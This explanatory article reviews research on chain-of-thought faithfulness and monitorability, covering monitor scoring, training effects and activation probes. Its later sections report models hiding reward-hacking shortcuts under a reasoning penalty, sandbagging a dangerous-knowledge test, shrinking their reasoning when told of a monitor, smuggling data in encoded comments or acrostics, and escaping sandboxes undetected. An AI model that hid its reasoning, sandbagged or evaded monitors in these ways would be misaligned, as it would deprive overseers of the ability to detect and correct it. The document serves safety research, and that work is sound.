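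Writing out reasoning can therefore be worthwhile even when the model's first guess is usually right. Suppose the first guess is right on 80 of 100 questions, and reasoning spoils one of these but corrects 13 of the other 20, for a final score of 92. On the 79 questions where the first guess was right and stayed right, the text looks performative in hindsight. But unless the model can identify in advance which questions need reasoning, it has to write the text on all 100 to gain those 12 points.

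Testing steps one at a time can also make useful text appear to have no effect. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied long addition and blocked a model's attention to the sentence where it had applied a carry. This disrupted the answer no more than blocking a random sentence. Also blocking the previous sentence, where the model had computed the carry, disrupted the answer clearly more than blocking a random pair of sentences. The model could apparently recover the carry from either sentence, so it needed only one of them.

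The evidence for performative reasoning is strongest where the probe, forced answering and the later text all agree from the start, as in many MMLU traces. An early answer from the probe is weaker evidence on its own, because the probe could also be reading a tentative guess.

### Whether training caused the gap

Boppana and colleagues didn't test a model from before reasoning training, so they can't show that this training made answers readable earlier or made the text reveal less about them. The study of tool choices has the same limitation, because switching off Qwen3-4B's reasoning doesn't undo its training.

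Early answers also occur in ordinary instruction-tuned models. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B-it is told to think step by step about a question whose answer is Canberra. From layer 27 of 34 onward, the logit lens ranks "Canberra" first at the question mark, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that probes applied before the reasoning predicted the final answer considerably less well in the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B than in instruction-tuned models, on every dataset but one. The researchers suggest that reasoning models do more of their reasoning in the text because reinforcement learning optimizes that text. The models differ in many other ways, so the result is only weak evidence that reasoning training caused the difference.

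*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* comes closer to a controlled comparison by pairing three DeepSeek-R1 distillations with Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models of the same size. Agreement between the internal signal and the text was 0.5 points lower in the distilled model at 7 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and 10.6 points lower at 32 billion. The difference at 32 billion shrinks to 1.2 points without one extreme benchmark result. The distilled models were also not trained from the instruction-tuned models they are compared with.

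At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, though their number hardly changed, from 10,096 to 9,674. The share fell because other mismatches became more common, mainly steps where the logit lens and the text disagreed with high confidence.

Dalton compared successive checkpoints of one model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which is a better design for this question. Linear probes recovered the carries about equally well after the imitation stage and after the final stage, reinforcement learning on checked answers, but the text changed more. When checkpoints answered from each other's traces, the final model's traces gave the highest accuracy whichever checkpoint read them. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when one model read other models' reasoning. Dalton's result suggests that the later training made the written steps more useful rather than more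 theatrical, at least for addition.

The starting checkpoint had already been trained on mathematics and reasoning data, so this comparison can't show what the first exposure to written steps does. Only the final model gained significantly from writing its steps (6.2 points), and its gain did not differ significantly from the first checkpoint's. Dalton also excluded unfinished answers, which were common for the final model on six-digit problems.

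Training could also produce more performative text without changing when the answer becomes readable. For example, a base model and a reasoning model might both favour the right option as soon as they have read an easy question, but the base model then writes two sentences before answering while the reasoning model writes forty paragraphs. To distinguish longer text from a change in the hidden states, researchers could apply forced answering and attention probes to Qwen2.5-32B and its DeepSeek-R1 distillation at the end of the question, and then again while both models read the same traces.

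## What training does to the readability of frontier models' reasoning

A model's hidden states can encode an answer before its text states it. This delay does little harm when the model is answering an exam question. It matters more when the model works as an agent with access to files and networks, because someone has to notice if it cheats or exceeds its permissions. Developers therefore use a second language model, called a monitor, to read the agent's actions, and often its chain of thought, and flag anything suspicious.

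If a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its wrong answers look the same whether it lacked the knowledge or failed on purpose (sandbagging). Its written reasoning can show which happened. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote "So choose C to be wrong" in its reasoning after being told it would not be deployed if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge.

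Such records have also helped in real incidents. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that AI systems that recently hacked other companies left a lot of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. In another incident, an OpenAI agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

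In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from several AI laboratories, called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". Because current models reason in human language, a monitor can check their reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, though it will miss some cases, as every other known method does. The opportunity is fragile because developers could make the reasoning less informative through decisions they make for other reasons, such as cost. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider this effect.

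Guan and colleagues list several ways models' reasoning could become harder to read. Developers might reward shorter reasoning or accidentally train on the content of the reasoning. Larger models might need less written reasoning, and new architectures might reason in continuous states instead of words.

### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that can't process French can't use reasoning written in French to make that prediction.

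A readable chain of thought doesn't have to describe everything that happens in the hidden states. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 while writing out a long multiplication. The written calculation is incomplete, but a monitor able to fill in the missing product can still follow it.

The score, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

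g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. If a monitor flags 80% of the traces in which a model cheated and clears 90% of the others, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging traces by coin toss scores 0.25, and flagging every trace scores 0.

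Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it can be used to compare models that cheat at different rates. But it doesn't measure what share of a monitor's alerts are false. If a model cheats in 10 of 1,000 traces, the monitor in the example catches 8 of the 10 but also flags 99 innocent traces. Over 90% of its alerts are then false, although its score is still 0.72.

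The researchers tested monitors in three ways:

- Intervention tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as ones that require a certain theorem, and ask whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests use behaviour that a program can verify. For example, if a model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

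### Length, reinforcement learning and model size

Monitorability generally rose with the length of the chain of thought. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI's article about the same research, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports exceptions, including very low monitorability scores on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear.

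Reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. One sandbagging test appeared to show a decline late in training, but Guan and colleagues later traced it to noise. The test compared 30 answers with an intervention and 30 without, and kept the problems where the intervention seemed to have an effect. Late in training the intervention had almost no effect, so most of the problems kept had passed by chance, and there was nothing in them for the monitor to detect.

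They corrected this by using 60% of the answers to select problems and the other 40% to calculate the score. The decline disappeared, but from about step 600 too few problems qualified for a reliable score, so this test provides no reliable evidence about monitorability in the later part of the run.

OpenAI pretrained a series of models with amounts of compute that differed by up to a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the smaller model a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that answers to MMLU questions were readable from activations earlier in larger models.

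### Google's accidental penalty

The OpenAI runs don't show what happens when training acts on the content of the reasoning itself, but a Google run does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

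If both figures describe the same set of tasks, they imply the following totals for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty:

| | Discussed | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| After | 35 | 20 | 54 |

(The last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) On this reading, the model took fewer shortcuts overall, but the number it took without mentioning them rose by over three quarters. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it discussed would have overestimated the improvement and missed this increase.

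The advantage formula used to train DeepSeek-R1 shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning costs 0.5:

| Attempts | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | +1.41 |
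| 2 | tries to solve the task properly and fails | 0 | −1.41 |

Training makes the model more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them and less likely to make honest attempts that fail. If the honest attempts had succeeded, they would have received as much reward as the unmentioned shortcuts, so the penalty could also have encouraged honest work. The penalty depends on what the model writes, so it affects the model's actions only to the extent that they correlate with the text.

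Leaving out a sentence probably also takes a smaller change to the model than learning to solve the task. If reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, the model may learn to omit the sentence before it learns to solve the task. Google's figures cover only behaviour, so they don't show whether the model still represented the shortcut in its hidden states.

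Google uses this case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Such mistakes don't all have the same effect. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the models grading training attempts were accidentally given access to the chain of thought in some OpenAI and Anthropic runs. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. A grader that can see the reasoning may give it little weight, whereas Google's penalty applied directly to the reasoning.

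### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in monitorability compared with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop occurred because Astra's chains of thought are shorter, are more often empty or nearly empty, and often leave out the evidence a monitor needs.

OpenAI also compared chains of thought of similar length. In three of the test environments, the gap between the models largely closed when the chains were long, but in two others it remained. One of these two uses health questions that include a patient's opinion. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning.

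When the comparison is matched for length, Astra's text is often no less informative. The comparison without matching is more relevant to someone monitoring the model in practice, because they can't read the missing text.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures. Astra was easier to catch because it usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. The better result on Astra isn't entirely reassuring, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to hide the figures.

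Astra's reasoning also changed when the model was told about a monitor. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy storage system, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks. The monitor then caught considerably fewer attacks, although nobody had asked the model to evade it. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every successful attack.

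Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect from actions. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to sandbag. When they were also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, and Sol on nearly 100%. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

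Astra cannot hide everything. In another test, it had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while working on a programming task. The problems normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor with access to everything always noticed the mathematics. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to misconduct that doesn't require written reasoning. However, a model could write out the harmless parts of a plan, such as how some software works, and leave only the incriminating step unwritten. The test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor was looking for any irrelevant mathematics.

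Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave or evade detection, so they are better evidence of what the model can conceal than of how often it would do so. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

### Control over written reasoning

The evidence had been more encouraging six months earlier. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and still broke it. A model that can't follow a simple rule about its reasoning probably can't reliably disguise that reasoning either.

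Astra does much better. The table combines OpenAI's results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens with tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body:

| Model | Control, OpenAI's test | Control, AISI's test | Mathematics without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% | 30.9 minutes |

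The last column gives each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model solves half the time. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems appeared in its training data.

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question only required recall, so the model didn't need any written steps. It resembles the MMLU questions on which probes could read the answer almost from the start, except that the text on those questions looked like deliberation.

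AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without writing out steps, Astra can solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing models to do it and has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

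AISI also tested a monitor that couldn't see the models' reasoning. AISI told the models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without its usual safeguards, refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the remaining runs, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complex actions.

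### How much comes from pretraining

AISI's findings and the results for Astra involve two different abilities of models, reasoning without writing it down and controlling what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that these abilities have partly different causes.

The ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, which OpenAI measures by perplexity:

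perplexity = exp(average of −log P(actual next token)).

A model that gives each actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If better pretraining raises this probability to 1/6, the perplexity falls to 6. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve harder problems without a chain of thought. Some architectural changes also helped.

Pretraining comes before reasoning training, so this result is evidence against reasoning training as the main cause of the growth in unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. But newer models usually differ in their later training as well as their perplexity, so a correlation across released models can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

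The same post cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. In the two-hop experiments, running the same layers again let a model look up a second fact without writing down the first, so looping could help explain Astra's unwritten reasoning. OpenAI is confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its text, but that is a separate question from whether they explain its unwritten reasoning.

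Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control, according to the November study. In the earlier March study, however, the control score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In Astra, control rose during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but has found that control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning. This could mean that a model can vary its written reasoning more freely when it depends on it less.

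So reasoning training may have contributed to Astra's control over its written reasoning, while pretraining probably explains much of its ability to work without written reasoning. None of these studies examined hidden states, so they don't show whether training created new representations or improved the use of existing ones.

Training can also make the text more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought z for carrying information about the model's own output y. This quantity, the mutual information, is the average of

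log [P(y | x, z) / P(y | x)],

where x is the prompt. If the output has a probability of 0.3 given the prompt alone and 0.9 given the reasoning as well, the term is log 3, or about 1.1. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative, including one that had learned to deceive a monitor.

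But text can predict an output without revealing what caused it. In the health questions, a plausible medical argument could predict Astra's answer very well and still omit that the patient's opinion influenced it. A reward for mutual information alone wouldn't necessarily correct this.

### What activations could add

If a model can leave incriminating content out of its text, monitors need another source of information. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that a model's activations can reveal misconduct that its text no longer shows.

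Reading activations could help most where both text and actions are uninformative, as in covert sandbagging. If a probe found the correct answer in a model's hidden states and the model then chose a wrong one, that would be evidence of deliberate failure, but not proof, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Probes could also flag traces for a person to examine when the probe's result conflicts with the text.

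But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. A monitor that reads "I could disable the log first" in a model's reasoning can recognise a plan that nobody anticipated, while a probe for sandbagging would probably miss it. Real misconduct is rare, so researchers mostly have to train probes on staged cases, and a probe may learn to recognise the staging instead. Probes easily pick up such cues, and in earlier experiments they responded to task format or alarming language rather than the property of interest.

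A probe may also stop working when the model changes. The harm probes that Tsatsos tested still worked after distillation, but developers would have to check every probe on every new version of a model. Penalising a model whenever a probe detects misconduct could also change the representation instead of the behaviour, much as Google's penalty changed the text. Outside researchers usually can't see the activations of commercial models.

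AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarizes the institute's May 2026 report, which is based on a literature review and 25 expert interviews. It concludes that emerging oversight methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the expected loss of current ones. AISI similarly found in December that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is gradually diminishing.
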